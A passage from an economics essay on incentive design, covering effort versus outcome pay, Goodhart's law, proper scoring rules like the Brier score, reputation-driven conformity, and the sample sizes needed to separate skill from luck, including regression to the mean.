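If the agent knows nothing special, *v* is zero and the overseer should pay for effort alone, as Holmström's result implies. If there is no luck, *b* is 1 and the overseer should pay for output alone. Otherwise both payments are positive. With *r* = *c* = 1, *v* = 0.5 and σ² = 0.25, the best version of each scheme gives:

| What the overseer pays for | *a* | *b* | Surplus |
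|---|---|---|---|
| Effort only | 1 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Output only | 0 | 0.83 | 0.521 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.563 |
| Effort, if the overseer also knew *θ* | n/a | n/a | 0.625 |

Rewarding both effort and output recovers half of the loss that the overseer's ignorance would cause if only effort were rewarded. This is consistent with the informativeness principle, because the overseer sees how hard the agent worked but not whether that was the right amount, and output carries some information about that.

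If the agent's signal is unreliable, *k*²*v*² replaces *v*². For example, an agent whose signal is right three times in four has *k* = 0.5, which lowers the best *b* from 0.5 to 0.2. Overseers should therefore put more weight on outcomes when the agent is more expert. This prediction is relevant to a field trial with health providers of differing skill.

### Why riskier jobs often carry more outcome pay

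The usual theory is that overseers should tie pay less closely to outcomes in riskier settings, because noise makes such pay expensive. Prendergast (2002) reviewed the evidence in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* and found little support for this. Of eleven studies of executives, three found a negative relationship between risk and outcome-based pay, three found a positive one and five found none. All three studies of sharecroppers, who farm someone else's land for part of the crop, found that the farmers kept a larger share where returns were more variable. Of five studies of franchising, which ties a shop manager's income closely to the shop's results, three found more franchising in riskier businesses and two found no relationship.

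Prendergast gives the example of a construction firm that runs projects in Canada and Armenia. The firm knows how to do business in Canada, so headquarters makes most of the decisions there, checks that the manager carries them out, and pays a salary with a small bonus. In Armenia, headquarters has little idea what the manager should be doing. It leaves the decisions to the manager and ties pay to the project's profit, because it has no other good way to align the manager's interests with its own.

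In the simplest version of the model, the agent can work on either of two activities that look equally good to the overseer. Their true values vary independently around the same average with a standard deviation *s*. The agent knows both values and enjoys one activity slightly more. If the overseer rewards effort, the agent works hard on its favourite, which is no better than average. Rewarding output instead leads the agent to choose the more valuable activity, which on average is worth *s*/√π, or about 0.56*s*, more.

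Suppose measuring output costs 0.5 more than watching effort, and the agent's enjoyment is worth 0.1. Under output pay, the agent chooses the less enjoyable activity half the time, for an average loss of another 0.05. The overseer should therefore pay for output when 0.56*s* exceeds 0.55, that is, when *s* is above about 0.98. With three activities, the threshold drops to about 0.67, because the best of three beats a random pick by more than the best of two does. On this account, complex jobs should have more outcome pay, provided a good overall measure exists.

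The threshold is higher when the agent can pass on some of what it knows. Prendergast considers an agent who names two of the three activities, its own favourite and the one best for the overseer, and an overseer who picks between them at random. With the same numbers, output pay is worthwhile only when *s* is above 1.22. This assumes the agent doesn't mind which other activity it names besides its favourite. When uncertainty is moderate, the overseer can also rule out the least promising activity, let the agent choose among the rest and still pay for effort.

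Prendergast's model assumes that agents are indifferent to risk, so it leaves out the cost of noise. The formula for *b* in the simplified version of Raith's model includes both uncertainty about what the agent should do, which raises *v*, and luck, which raises σ². If a country becomes twice as uncertain in both respects, *v*² and σ² both quadruple, so the best *b* doesn't change. Studies that measure only how much returns vary can't separate the two kinds of uncertainty, so their mixed results are not surprising.

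The evidence for Prendergast's explanation is partly indirect. Eight studies found that firms franchise more where shops are harder to supervise, for instance because they are far from headquarters. This fits his explanation but also the ordinary one, in which the firm cannot see the agent's choices. His more distinctive claim, that uncertainty leads firms to delegate and delegation leads them to pay for outcomes, is hard to test directly because researchers rarely observe how much discretion a worker has.

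*Revisiting the Trade-off Between Risk and Incentives*, by Corgnet and Hernán-González, reports a laboratory experiment that varied the noise between effort and output. When there was more noise, overseers offered more fixed pay and less performance pay, as the usual theory predicts. This makes it more likely that the positive relationship between risk and incentives in field data comes from something other than noise, such as delegation. The agents also produced substantially more in the noisy condition despite weaker incentives, which neither the usual theory nor the delegation theory predicts.

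### Measures that miss part of the goal

Prendergast's result can reverse if uncertainty also makes output easier to manipulate. A surgeon paid according to patients' death rates may avoid risky cases. Colleagues will probably notice if the surgeon avoids a tricky appendectomy, because they know what normal practice looks like. They are less likely to notice in experimental surgery, which has no standard guidelines. The overseer's measure of how well the surgeon used their knowledge is therefore least reliable in the cases where the overseer has the most to gain from that knowledge.

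Steven Kerr's 1975 article on "the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B" made the general problem famous. One of Kerr's examples was universities that hope for good teaching but reward research. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom formalized the problem in 1991. When a job has several parts and the overseer can measure only some, strong rewards for those parts draw effort away from the rest, so a flat wage can be better.

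Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, give a formula for how strongly to reward a measure that only partly matches the goal. For each activity, let *f* be what a unit of effort adds to the goal and *g* what it adds to the measure. The best bonus per unit of the measure is

Σ*fg* / (Σ*g*² + *r*σ²)

where the sums run over the activities, and σ² is again the variance of luck. Take a teacher who can teach or drill pupils for the test. Teaching adds 1 to pupils' education and 1 to their scores, while drilling adds nothing to their education and 1 to their scores. With no luck at all, the best bonus is 1/2. The teacher splits effort equally between the two, and the school gets half the surplus it would get if it could pay for education directly. If drilling raises scores by 2 instead, the best bonus falls to 1/5 and the school gets only a fifth of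 that surplus.

A measure can therefore be free of noise and still be a poor basis for pay. Averaging over more pupils would reduce the effect of luck, but the teacher would drill just as much. Kaarbøe and Olsen note that even dropping the bonus may not stop the drilling, because a school may take high scores as a sign of talent and reward them later with a raise.

Measures of what the agent does have the same weakness. A clinic can count the patients a doctor sees but not how much care each one receives. If it pays per patient, and seeing more patients leaves less time for each, care suffers. Nannerup and Olsen find that this gives the overseer a further reason to pay partly for outcomes, even if the outcome measure is only weakly correlated with the real outcome. In their model the agent doesn't mind risk for its own sake, so a noisy measure costs less to use than it would with most employees.

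What the agent knows can also make outcome pay worse. George Baker showed in 1992 that letting an informed agent choose freely and paying by a performance measure can be best, but that the agent may use the same freedom to serve the measure. Prendergast adapts the idea. Effort always adds 1 to true output, but it adds *μ* to measured output, where *μ* averages 1 and only the agent knows its value on the day. The agent then works hard on days when effort moves the measure, whether or not it does more good. The best share of measured output to pay is

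1 / (1 + variance of *μ*)

which has the same form as the best share for an agent who dislikes risk, although this agent doesn't. With a variance of 1, the share is one half, and half the surplus from effort disappears. An agent's knowledge of what helps the overseer is a reason to pay for outcomes, and its knowledge of what moves the measure is a reason not to.

### Goodhart's law and the rabbits

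Goodhart's law covers both kinds of gaming. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* illustrates it with a city that tried to get rid of rats by paying residents for rat tails. Residents turned in thousands of tails, but people soon noticed live rats without tails, perhaps left alive to breed, and some residents had begun farming rats.

In the rabbits debate, Goodhart's law supports rewarding hunters for rabbits as long as the tribe wants rabbits and can count them, because the measure is then the goal itself. An approved hunting method is only a proxy for rabbits, and a tribe that rewards the method will get hunters who follow it even in valleys with no rabbits.

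The law supports rewarding choices when the outcome being counted is also a stand-in for what the overseer wants, as the rat tails were. Even the number of rabbits caught is a stand-in if the tribe also wants rabbits next year and this year's hunters catch the breeding stock. The tribe might then do better to reward hunters for choosing to leave young rabbits alone.

Both sides can invoke the law because measures of choices and measures of outcomes can each diverge from the goal. To apply it, the overseer has to ask how easily an agent could improve each measure without advancing the goal. This is hard to do with the number of rabbits brought home this week, but easy with time spent in the woods with a bow.

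### Paying for honest forecasts

An overseer could also keep the decision and ask the expert for advice. *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* compares this with delegation when the overseer and the expert have only partly shared goals. An expert with the authority to decide finds out which option it prefers and chooses that. An overseer who asks for advice discounts it and loses some of what the expert knows. If the overseer asks for a probability and can later see what happened, it can set rewards so that the expert does best by answering honestly.

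A *scoring rule* rewards an agent based on the probability it states and the outcome. The rule is *proper* if the agent expects the highest reward from stating the probability it really believes. The best-known example is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. It is a penalty of (*r* − *x*)², where *r* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

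Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, turn this into a payment of 100 × [1 − (*r* − *x*)²] to an analyst who thinks a project has a 75% chance of success. The last two rows of this table extend their example:

| Stated probability | Pay if it succeeds | Pay if it fails | Average at a true belief of 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| 75% | 93.75 | 43.75 | 81.25 |
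| 90% | 99 | 19 | 79 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 75 |

For an analyst who believes *q* and states *r*, average pay works out to

100 × [1 − *q*(1 − *q*) − (*r* − *q*)²]

The stated probability appears only in the last term, which penalizes the distance between that probability and the analyst's belief, so the analyst avoids the penalty by reporting that belief honestly.

Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property. Suppose the overseer instead pays 100 times the probability the analyst gave to the result that occurred. An analyst who is 75% confident then earns 62.5 on average by reporting that honestly but 75 by claiming certainty, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

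A proper scoring rule would help in the version of the club bet where the friend puts the chance of winning at 90% and the overseer puts it at 10%, because nobody would have to decide in advance whose estimate to trust. Under the Brier-type payment, a loss would earn the friend 19 and the overseer 99, and a win would earn the friend 99 and the overseer 19. If the friend is right about the odds, the friend would average 91 over many such bets and the overseer 27.

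Luck still affects each payment, so people who dislike risk have a reason to hedge. A sufficiently cautious analyst prefers a certain 75 to a gamble between 93.75 and 43.75, and will say 50%. Liu and Saona survey several remedies. An overseer who knows how the agent values money can adjust the payments to match. For an agent who values money by its square root, the overseer would pay in proportion to the square of the score. An overseer who doesn't know can use the score to set the agent's chance of winning a fixed prize, so that a score of 93.75 gives a 93.75% chance. Agents who want the best chance of the prize then have no reason to hedge.

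A rule that rewards honest reports may still pay too little for the analyst to do the research. Suppose the analyst starts at 50% and research would move the estimate to either 75% or 25%. Under the Brier-type rule, research raises average pay from 75 to 81.25, a gain of 6.25. A plain bet that pays 100 for naming the right result and nothing otherwise raises it from 50 to 75, a gain of 25. An analyst whose research costs 10 would do it under the bet but not under the Brier-type rule. But with the bet, the overseer learns only which result the analyst thinks more likely.

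Liu and Saona show that when payments have a fixed minimum and maximum and there are two possible results, a rule of this shape gives the strongest incentive to do research, even for a risk-averse agent. The rule has one set of payments for all forecasts above the starting estimate and another for all forecasts below it. *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules* (2022) instead studies how to minimize payments when none may be negative, which is the problem the overseer faced in the obedience example.

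Scoring rules suit advisers better than managers, because a manager can change the result. The analyst who thinks success is 75% likely earns 81.25 on average by being honest. A manager who could sabotage the project would earn 100 by forecasting certain failure and then causing it. A separate bonus of more than 25 for success removes this temptation. The bonus doesn't depend on the forecast, so the manager still does best by forecasting honestly.

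## Formal models of agents who want to look competent

A scoring rule fixes what an expert will earn for each result before anyone knows the result, but praise and criticism are rarely fixed in advance. An overseer looks at what the agent did and how it turned out, and forms an opinion of the agent. That opinion is much of the reward, because it affects whom the overseer promotes, rehires or listens to next time. Economists call an agent's interest in such opinions *career concerns*. The overseers in this section's models have no outcome bias and draw the correct conclusion from everything they see, but agents can still make worse decisions when the overseer sees more.

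### Prat's example

*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) gives an example in which an overseer does better by not seeing the agent's choice. The example is abstract, but it could describe managers who must either expand a business or hold back. Expanding is right if demand is about to rise, which happens half the time, and holding back is right otherwise. Half of managers are good. When demand is about to rise, a good manager always has a hunch to expand. When it isn't, a good manager's hunch is no better than a coin toss. A bad manager's hunches are always coin tosses. Managers don't know which type they are, and they care only how likely the overseer thinks they are to be good.

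The hunches are worth following, because a hunch to expand is right 60% of the time and a hunch to hold back is right 67% of the time.

Suppose managers do follow their hunches, and the overseer sees both the decision and what happened to demand. The overseer should then believe that a manager is good with these probabilities:

| | Demand rises | Demand doesn't rise |
|---|---|---|
| **Manager expands** | 2/3 | 1/2 |
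| **Manager holds back** | 0 | 1/2 |

When demand rises, all the good managers and half of the bad ones have expanded, so two thirds of those who expanded are good and all of those who held back are bad. When demand doesn't rise, half of each type has expanded, so the overseer learns nothing from the choice about whether a manager is good.

Expanding is never worse for a manager's reputation than holding back, and it is better if demand rises. Consider a manager with a hunch to hold back, who puts the chance of rising demand at one third:

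hold back: 1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3

expand: 1/3 × 2/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 5/9

This manager will expand, despite thinking that it is probably the wrong decision.

The overseer can work this out too. If all managers expand regardless of their hunches, expanding is no longer evidence of ability, and the overseer still believes that each manager is good with probability 1/2. A manager gains nothing by holding back if the overseer thinks no better of managers who do. The business makes the right decision half the time.

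Now suppose the overseer sees only whether the decision turned out to be right. Managers who follow their hunches are right three quarters of the time when demand rises and half the time when it doesn't, or 5/8 overall. The overseer's belief that the manager is good rises to 3/5 after a success and falls to 1/3 after a failure. (Prat's paper gives 2/5 for a failure, but that must be a slip, since the two beliefs, weighted by how often each result occurs, have to average 1/2.) A manager can now look good only by succeeding, so following the hunch is best. The overseer gets better decisions and also learns something about which managers are good.

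### When the overseer should look

Seeing the decision does harm in this example because a hunch to expand reflects much better on the manager than a hunch to hold back. Of the managers with a hunch to expand, 3/5 are good, compared with 1/3 of those with a hunch to hold back. Prat calls the more flattering signal the "smart" one. If it is only slightly smarter, an agent who received the other signal would rather be right than pretend. If it is much smarter, the agent would rather pretend and risk being wrong, so all agents make the same choice. Prat proves that the overseer should see the choice in the first case but not in the second.

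In the example, the dividing line depends on how well good managers recognize that demand isn't about to rise. The table shows how often managers make the right decision:

| Good manager's accuracy when demand doesn't rise | Overseer sees only the outcome | Overseer also sees the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62.5% | 50% |
| 70% | 67.5% | 50% |
| 80% | 70% | 70% |

The switch comes at 75%. Above it, managers follow their hunches whether or not the overseer sees their decisions, and seeing the decisions helps the overseer tell good managers from bad ones. Prat also considered agents who know something about their own ability. They have less reason to conform, but the main results still hold.

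An overseer who plans not to look at managers' choices will be tempted to break that plan, because once honest managers have decided, the overseer would always learn more by looking. The temptation is greatest when one signal is much stronger evidence of a manager's ability than the other, which is also when managers who expect the overseer to look will conform. The overseer faces a version of the commitment problem that arises with penalties for bad luck.

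### Why the informativeness principle fails

Holmström's informativeness principle implies that extra information about a choice can help an overseer and never hurts. His overseer decides in advance how each piece of information will affect pay, and can therefore promise to ignore anything that would distort the choice. In the 2002 version of Prat's paper, by contrast, the agent's wage cannot depend on current performance, and the agent tries to maximize the chance of keeping the job. The overseer decides whom to keep after seeing what happened, and cannot promise to ignore evidence that counts against an agent.

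A contract that pays a bonus for success could fix the problem in this example. Expanding against a hunch raises the manager's expected reputation by 5/9 − 1/3 = 2/9 but lowers the chance of success by 1/3, so a bonus of at least 2/3 keeps the manager honest even when the overseer sees the decision. The unit is the value to the manager of moving the overseer from certainty that the manager is bad to certainty that the manager is good. For someone early in a career, the bonus could therefore be very large. Prat notes that career concerns remain strong even when pay depends on results, and that the crucial missing element is a long-term contract.

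Prat's argument therefore applies best to people whose reward depends mostly on how competent others think they are, such as many civil servants, advisers and junior staff. A salesperson on a large commission has less reason to worry about whether their choice of customers to call looks clever.

### Waiting for the outcome

Conformity is an even worse problem when the overseer can see choices but not outcomes. For example, voters learn of a health system reform as soon as the government announces it, but its effects may take years to appear. Until then, voters can judge the politicians behind it only by whether a competent politician would choose that kind of reform.

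Prat shows that the more often the overseer sees outcomes, the more often the overseer can safely see choices too. Good managers who are 80% accurate when demand doesn't rise, for example, follow their hunches if the overseer sees every decision and outcome. If the overseer sees every decision but only some outcomes, a manager with a hunch to hold back could expand without being found wrong. With these numbers, the manager follows the hunch only if the overseer sees the outcome at least 66% of the time.

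This is an argument for disclosing choices late. Prat reports that more than 30 countries had open-government codes, and all of them allowed some secrecy while officials were still deciding. Sweden, which had the oldest such law, gave citizens no right to information about a decision until the government had implemented it. These rules fit the model, though governments have other reasons to like secrecy.

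Prat also cites a 1992 study by Josef Lakonishok, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, who found that American pension funds earned lower returns on their shares than mutual funds did. Pension-fund clients discuss strategy with managers before choosing a fund, while mutual-fund investors mostly look at the yearly return. The managers whose choices received more scrutiny did worse, as Prat's model predicts. But the two kinds of fund also have different clients and managers, so the comparison supports the model only weakly.

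### When seeing outcomes hurts

Fox and Van Weelden (2012), in *Costly transparency*, show that letting the overseer see outcomes can make an expert's decisions worse when one kind of error is much more harmful than the other. Earlier models of this kind had found that it could only improve them. An expert who knows that the overseer will see the outcome may become more likely to choose whatever is probably right, even when the overseer would prefer the choice that is probably wrong in order to avoid the worse error.

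Suppose one bridge in ten is dangerous, and the public judges each inspector by a single bridge. Half of the inspectors are good and always know whether their bridge is dangerous. The other half know they are bad and can see only whether a bridge looks suspicious. All the dangerous bridges look suspicious, but so do a third of the safe ones, so a suspicious bridge has a 25% chance of being dangerous. The public loses 1 if an inspector closes a safe bridge and 10 if an inspector leaves a dangerous one open. The public would like bad inspectors to close every suspicious bridge, because the expected loss is 0.75 from closing it and 2.5 from leaving it open.

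If the public sees only which bridges the inspectors close, bad inspectors avoid detection by closing bridges as often as good ones do, which means closing a quarter of the suspicious bridges. For every 100 bridges they inspect, they leave 7.5 dangerous ones open and close 7.5 safe ones, for a total loss of 82.5.

If the public also finds out which bridges were dangerous, a bad inspector does better by leaving a suspicious bridge open. There is a 75% chance that the bridge is safe, and closing a safe bridge would reveal that the inspector is bad, because good inspectors never do that. Leaving it open carries only a 25% chance of exposure. Closing the bridge would prove the inspector good if it turned out to be dangerous, but that 25% chance of full credit is worth less than a 75% chance of being thought as good as the average inspector. Bad inspectors therefore close nothing. They now make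 10 errors per 100 bridges instead of 15, but all 10 are dangerous bridges left open, so the cost rises to 100.

Fox and Van Weelden add that when one state of the world is initially much more likely than the other, the overseer should see either the choice or its outcome, but not both. Prat's advice to disclose choices along with their outcomes therefore needs care where disasters are rare, because guessing that no disaster will happen is nearly always right.

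Hiding the choice doesn't always solve the problem of rare disasters either. In Fox and Van Weelden's *Hoping for the best, unprepared for the worst*, voters see only outcomes and use them to judge a policymaker's ability. If a catastrophe is rare enough, the policymaker neglects to prevent it and works on other things that benefit voters. Preventing a disaster that had a 1% chance of happening makes no difference to the outcome 99 times out of 100.

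### Echoing the overseer

Sometimes nobody ever learns the right answer, and the overseer can only compare the agent's view with their own. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) shows that workers then have a reason to conform to their supervisor's opinion.

Suppose a question has two equally likely answers. An adviser who studies it will be right 90% of the time, and the boss's own hunch is right 60% of the time. The boss pays the adviser for agreeing with that hunch, because there is nothing else to check the advice against. An adviser who does the research and reports it honestly will agree with the boss

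0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58%

of the time. A random guess would agree 50% of the time, so there is some reward for research. But an adviser who finds out what the boss thinks can agree every time, and the boss is left with advice that is right only 60% of the time.

In Prendergast's model, a firm may do best to give up incentive pay so that workers have no reason to distort their reports. But workers on a flat wage also have less reason to put effort into research.

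Bosses could also keep their opinions to themselves until the advice is in, and would have good reason to if they wanted only the best estimate. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men*, a post by the economist Robin Hanson, objects that the bosses of real yes-men make their opinions clear. Hanson conjectures that these bosses' own superiors will think less of a manager whose subordinates disagree with them, a pressure the original model leaves out.

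### Herding and slow updating

Agents can also copy each other to protect their reputations. In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990), managers imitate other managers' investments and ignore their own information. Good managers in this model tend to make the same mistakes because they respond to the same misleading evidence. A manager who fails along with everyone else may therefore have been unlucky, while one who fails alone looks incompetent.

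Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on the paper, show that managers may herd even if good managers' mistakes are unrelated. Suppose an investment has a 55% chance of paying off, and each manager's private information is right 60% of the time. The first manager gets good news and invests. The second sees this and raises their estimate to about 65%, then gets bad news privately, which brings it back to 55%. Investing is still more likely to prove right than wrong, so a manager who wants to look like a good forecaster invests. If a success gains 1 and a failure loses 2, the owners lose 0.35 on average, so they would want this manager to stay out. As with the bridges, the owners care about what each error costs, not just how often the manager is right.

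Concern for reputation can also make people slow to admit a mistake. In Grenadier, Malenko and Strebulaev's *Investment Busts, Reputation, and the Temptation to Blend in with the Crowd* (2013), managers keep bad projects going because abandoning them would reflect badly on their ability. When a public shock forces some projects to close regardless of who runs them, many other managers take the chance to close theirs as well. Managers who expect such a shock have even more reason to wait.

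Forecasters face a similar temptation. Christiano (2018), in *Epistemic incentives and sluggish updating*, imagines that Bob put the chance of a recession at 75% in January and believes it is 50% in February. If he reports 50%, people will immediately conclude that his first forecast was poor, but if he sticks to 75%, a recession may still prove him right. So he has a reason to update slowly, perhaps without noticing.

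Under the Brier-type payment in the previous section, sticking to 75% would lower Bob's average pay for the February forecast from 75 to 68.75. He may accept this small loss if people think much less of forecasters who change their minds. But observers have a good reason to look at changes, because the truth may take years to emerge, while a forecaster's later beliefs are available much sooner and are usually closer to the truth than the earlier ones.

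Christiano suggests that observers shouldn't count changes of belief directly as evidence against a forecaster, and should disapprove of slow updating. He also suggests explicitly predicting other people's changes of belief. If Bob's forecast falls from 75% to 65% and then to 58%, an observer can guess that the next one will be lower. An honest forecaster's next change should be unpredictable, because someone who expects to be at 50% next month should already be there.

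### Asking for reasons

An overseer could ask agents to explain their choices. In Prat's example, this would solve the problem completely if the overseer could verify the explanation. A manager's reputation would then depend only on the hunch and on what happened to demand, so a manager with a hunch to hold back could do so without further harm to their reputation. Likewise, a forecaster who can point to new employment figures has a good defence for changing a forecast.

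In the model, asking managers for an explanation achieves nothing if the overseer can't verify it, because managers who expand against their hunches will claim they had a hunch to expand. Laboratory experiments on people who must justify their decisions test how far this holds in practice.

Most explanations for a decision can be only partly verified. A doctor can show a court the result of a blood test, but not everything noticed while examining the patient. Kuvalekar, Ramos and Schneider (2021), in *The Wrong Kind of Information*, study agents who have both verifiable and unverifiable evidence. Some agents want to take a risky action only when it is likely to succeed, while others are biased and always want to take it. If the action fails, a court looks at the verifiable evidence, judges how likely the agent is to be biased, and decides on a penalty. Unbiased agents expect this, so they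 rely too much on the evidence they can show the court and too little on the rest.

Suppose a treatment works for half of all patients. The doctor has a test that is right 60% of the time and an examination that is right 80% of the time, and the two make errors independently. An unbiased doctor values a success at 1 and a failure at −1, while a biased doctor gets 1 from treating, whether or not the treatment works. Suppose the court penalizes doctors whose treatment fails after a negative test.

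If the test is negative but the examination is positive, the treatment has a 73% chance of working, and the patient should have it. The unbiased doctor will go ahead as long as the penalty is below 1.67. If both are negative, the treatment has an 86% chance of failing, and a penalty above 1.17 will stop the biased doctor. Any penalty between 1.17 and 1.67 therefore stops the biased doctor in the second case without deterring the unbiased doctor in the first.

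If the test improves to 70%, the treatment still has a 63% chance of working after a negative test and a positive examination. But the unbiased doctor will now go ahead in that case only if the penalty is below 0.71, while stopping the biased doctor when both results are negative requires a penalty above 1.11. No penalty can do both, so the court's options are worse with the better test. Kuvalekar and colleagues prove that improving the verifiable evidence can make decisions worse overall, even when lawmakers set the best possible maximum penalty.

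Improving the evidence that the court can't see always helps in their model. If the examination is right 90% of the time and the test is still right 70% of the time, any penalty between 1.05 and 2.86 works. The unbiased doctor is confident enough in the examination to risk a penalty, and the biased doctor is more likely to fail when both results are negative.

Agents may also want to prove that they are impartial. In Fox's *Government transparency and policymaking*, voters worry that a lawmaker is an ideologue, and the lawmaker knows more than they do about which policy is appropriate. Making it easier for voters to see what the lawmaker chose can then do harm. Having the lawmaker give reasons would help only to the extent that voters could check them, and voters can't check the lawmaker's better information.

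## How many outcomes separate a good choice from a lucky one

An overseer who can't judge a choice directly learns little about it from one result if good and bad choices succeed at similar rates. Suppose a good choice succeeds 60% of the time and a bad one 50%. An overseer who praises every success and criticizes every failure will criticize the good choice 40% of the time and praise the bad one half the time. If the overseer starts from even odds that the choice is good, one success raises that probability to 55% and one failure lowers it to 44%.

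### The sample-size calculation

With more results, the overseer can set a pass mark for the success rate. Suppose the overseer wants a bad choice to pass no more than 5% of the time (a one-sided error rate of 5%) and a good choice to pass at least 80% of the time (a power of 80%). Over *n* attempts, the observed success rate varies around the true rate *p* with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The pass mark has to be 1.645 standard deviations above the bad choice's 50% and 0.84 standard deviations below the good choice's 60%. Both conditions hold once

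1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5/*n*) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4/*n*) = 0.6 − 0.5

which gives an *n* of about 153. The pass mark is then about 87 successes, and one good choice in five still falls short of it.

The number rises steeply as the gap narrows, because halving the gap roughly quadruples *n*:

| Good choice's success rate (bad choice: 50%) | Outcomes needed | Time at one decision a week |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15 | 3 to 4 months |
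| 70% | 37 | 8 to 9 months |
| 60% | 153 | 3 years |
| 55% | 617 | 12 years |
| 52% | about 3,900 | 74 years |

These figures assume that the overseer already knows the bad choice's success rate. If both rates are unknown, the overseer needs about 305 outcomes of each choice to tell 60% from 50%. An overseer who does know the bad choice's rate can reduce the average number of outcomes needed by checking after every result and stopping once the evidence is strong enough. With the same error rates, this takes about 95 outcomes on average if the choice is good and 66 if it is bad.

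In poker, telling skill from luck can take tens of thousands of hands. In 2015, four professionals played 80,000 hands over seven days against a program called Claudico. The program lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is the larger of the two compulsory opening bets), which professionals consider a huge margin. Yet *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) reports that the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

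Rewarding a single outcome can still motivate an agent who knows the odds before choosing, as with the earlier bonus for careful work. A long record matters when the overseer uses results to find out which choice is better, to teach an agent who doesn't know which is better, or to decide which agents to keep.

### When repetition averages luck out

One commenter on *Don't punish yourself for bad luck* proposed rewarding good outcomes, punishing bad ones, and relying on repetition to correct the mistakes. The commenter conceded that people will learn the wrong lesson from some results, but said they can group similar decisions until there are enough results for luck to average out. Another commenter replied that learning this way is slow, because much of the feedback is irrelevant and none of it shows which step went wrong (the problem of credit assignment).

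The first commenter is right about decisions that are frequent, similar and quick to resolve. A company that sends out a thousand letters a day can tell a 60% response rate from a 50% one within a day. An overseer of many agents can also pool their results. If fifty people each face the same choice three times, the overseer has 150 outcomes and can learn which option is better far sooner than any of them could alone. The pooled results are very little help in judging any one of the fifty, though.

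But many decisions are made too rarely to produce that many outcomes. A manager who makes one major hire a month would need nearly 13 years to reach 153. Judging how well someone avoids rare disasters takes even more outcomes, because most of them carry almost no information. To tell a 1% accident rate from a 2% rate, an overseer needs roughly 800 to 1,000 operations, depending on which of the two mistakes is limited to 5%. Other decisions take too long to show results. The people who design a health reform, for example, will probably have moved on before anyone can praise or criticize them for its effects.

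Mixing different kinds of decisions can also make a real difference harder to detect. Suppose half of a manager's decisions are hires, which succeed 60% of the time, and half are pricing decisions, which succeed 50% of the time. The combined rate is 55%, so the overseer would need 617 decisions to distinguish the manager from one who succeeds half the time at everything. If the overseer looked only at hires, 153 would be enough, and the manager would make that many in about 306 decisions. The overseer should therefore group decisions by kind, but each split leaves fewer results in every group.

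Repetition also fails if the same luck affects many outcomes together. A bank officer's loans may all go bad in one recession. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* outcomes are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.02, 150 loans are worth about 38 independent loans, and no number of loans is ever worth more than 50. The officer's overseer can't reach 153 by waiting for more loans from the same period, and has to wait for different economic conditions.

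When an overseer judges many agents, at least one will usually do well by luck. Lane's *Regression Toward the Mean* simulates 25 people who each try to predict 12 coin flips. Most of them get between 5 and 8 right, but one gets 10. Any given person has only about a 2% chance of doing at least that well, but the chance that at least one of the 25 does is 39%. Even the careful test with 153 outcomes would pass at least one of 25 bad decision-makers 72% of the time.

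### Regression to the mean

The best prediction for Lane's star guesser is 6 correct guesses on the next 12 flips. This is an example of *regression to the mean*. When luck affects results, an unusually good or bad result tends to be followed by one closer to the average, because the luck that helped produce it is unlikely to repeat.

An overseer who responds to each result can easily mistake chance for the effect of feedback. Suppose an agent always makes the good choice and succeeds 60% of the time, regardless of feedback. If the overseer praises every success and criticizes every failure, the result after praise will be worse 40% of the time and never better, while the result after criticism will be better 60% of the time and never worse. The overseer could easily conclude that criticism helps and praise harms, even though neither has any effect.

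The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once told Israeli flight instructors that praise works better than punishment. *Mean and Regressive* (Farrell, 2010) places the talk in Jerusalem in the mid-1960s. A veteran instructor objected that cadets he praised for a clean manoeuvre usually did worse the next time, while cadets he screamed at usually did better. Kahneman then had everyone present throw two coins at a target behind them, with no feedback. Most of those who did best on the first throw did worse on the second, and most of those who did worst on the first throw improved.

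To see how large the effect can be, suppose cadets' landings score 70 on average. Differences in skill have a standard deviation of 5 and luck has a standard deviation of 10, so skill accounts for 25/(25 + 100), or a fifth, of the variance. A cadet's next score should then be, on average,

70 + 0.2 × (last score − 70)

A cadet who has just scored 90 will average 74 on the next landing and has a 93% chance of doing worse than 90. A cadet who has just scored 50 will average 66. If praise adds 3 points to the next landing and criticism takes off 3, the praised cadet still falls by 13 points on average and the criticized one still rises by 13. An instructor who judged feedback by these changes would wrongly conclude that praise hurts and criticism helps, and would become more certain of it with experience.

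Amos Tversky and Kahneman made the same point in 1974, in a passage reprinted by Decision Science News, writing that the changes would usually occur even if the instructor did not respond. Duke University's *The Regression Effect* describes the episode as a study of flight training, but Kahneman's account is of an instructor's recollections. These illustrate the mistake but do not measure how praise affected the cadets. To measure that, an instructor could praise a random half of the cadets who landed well and say nothing to the others. With the numbers above, detecting an effect of 3 points would take about 165 cadets in each half.

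Paul Schaffner tested the illusion in an experiment published in 1985. Participants tried to get a schoolboy to arrive on time, and could praise him, reprimand him or say nothing after each arrival. Schaffner had fixed the arrival times in advance, so the participants' comments had no effect. Most participants still concluded that reprimands worked better than praise. *Punishment Without Cause* (Notz, Boschman and Bruning, 2001) reports a field experiment in which the subordinates' performance was entirely random. It found partial support for the idea that leaders learn to prefer punishment. The illusion is probably real, but not every overseer falls for it in every setting.

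### The hot stove effect

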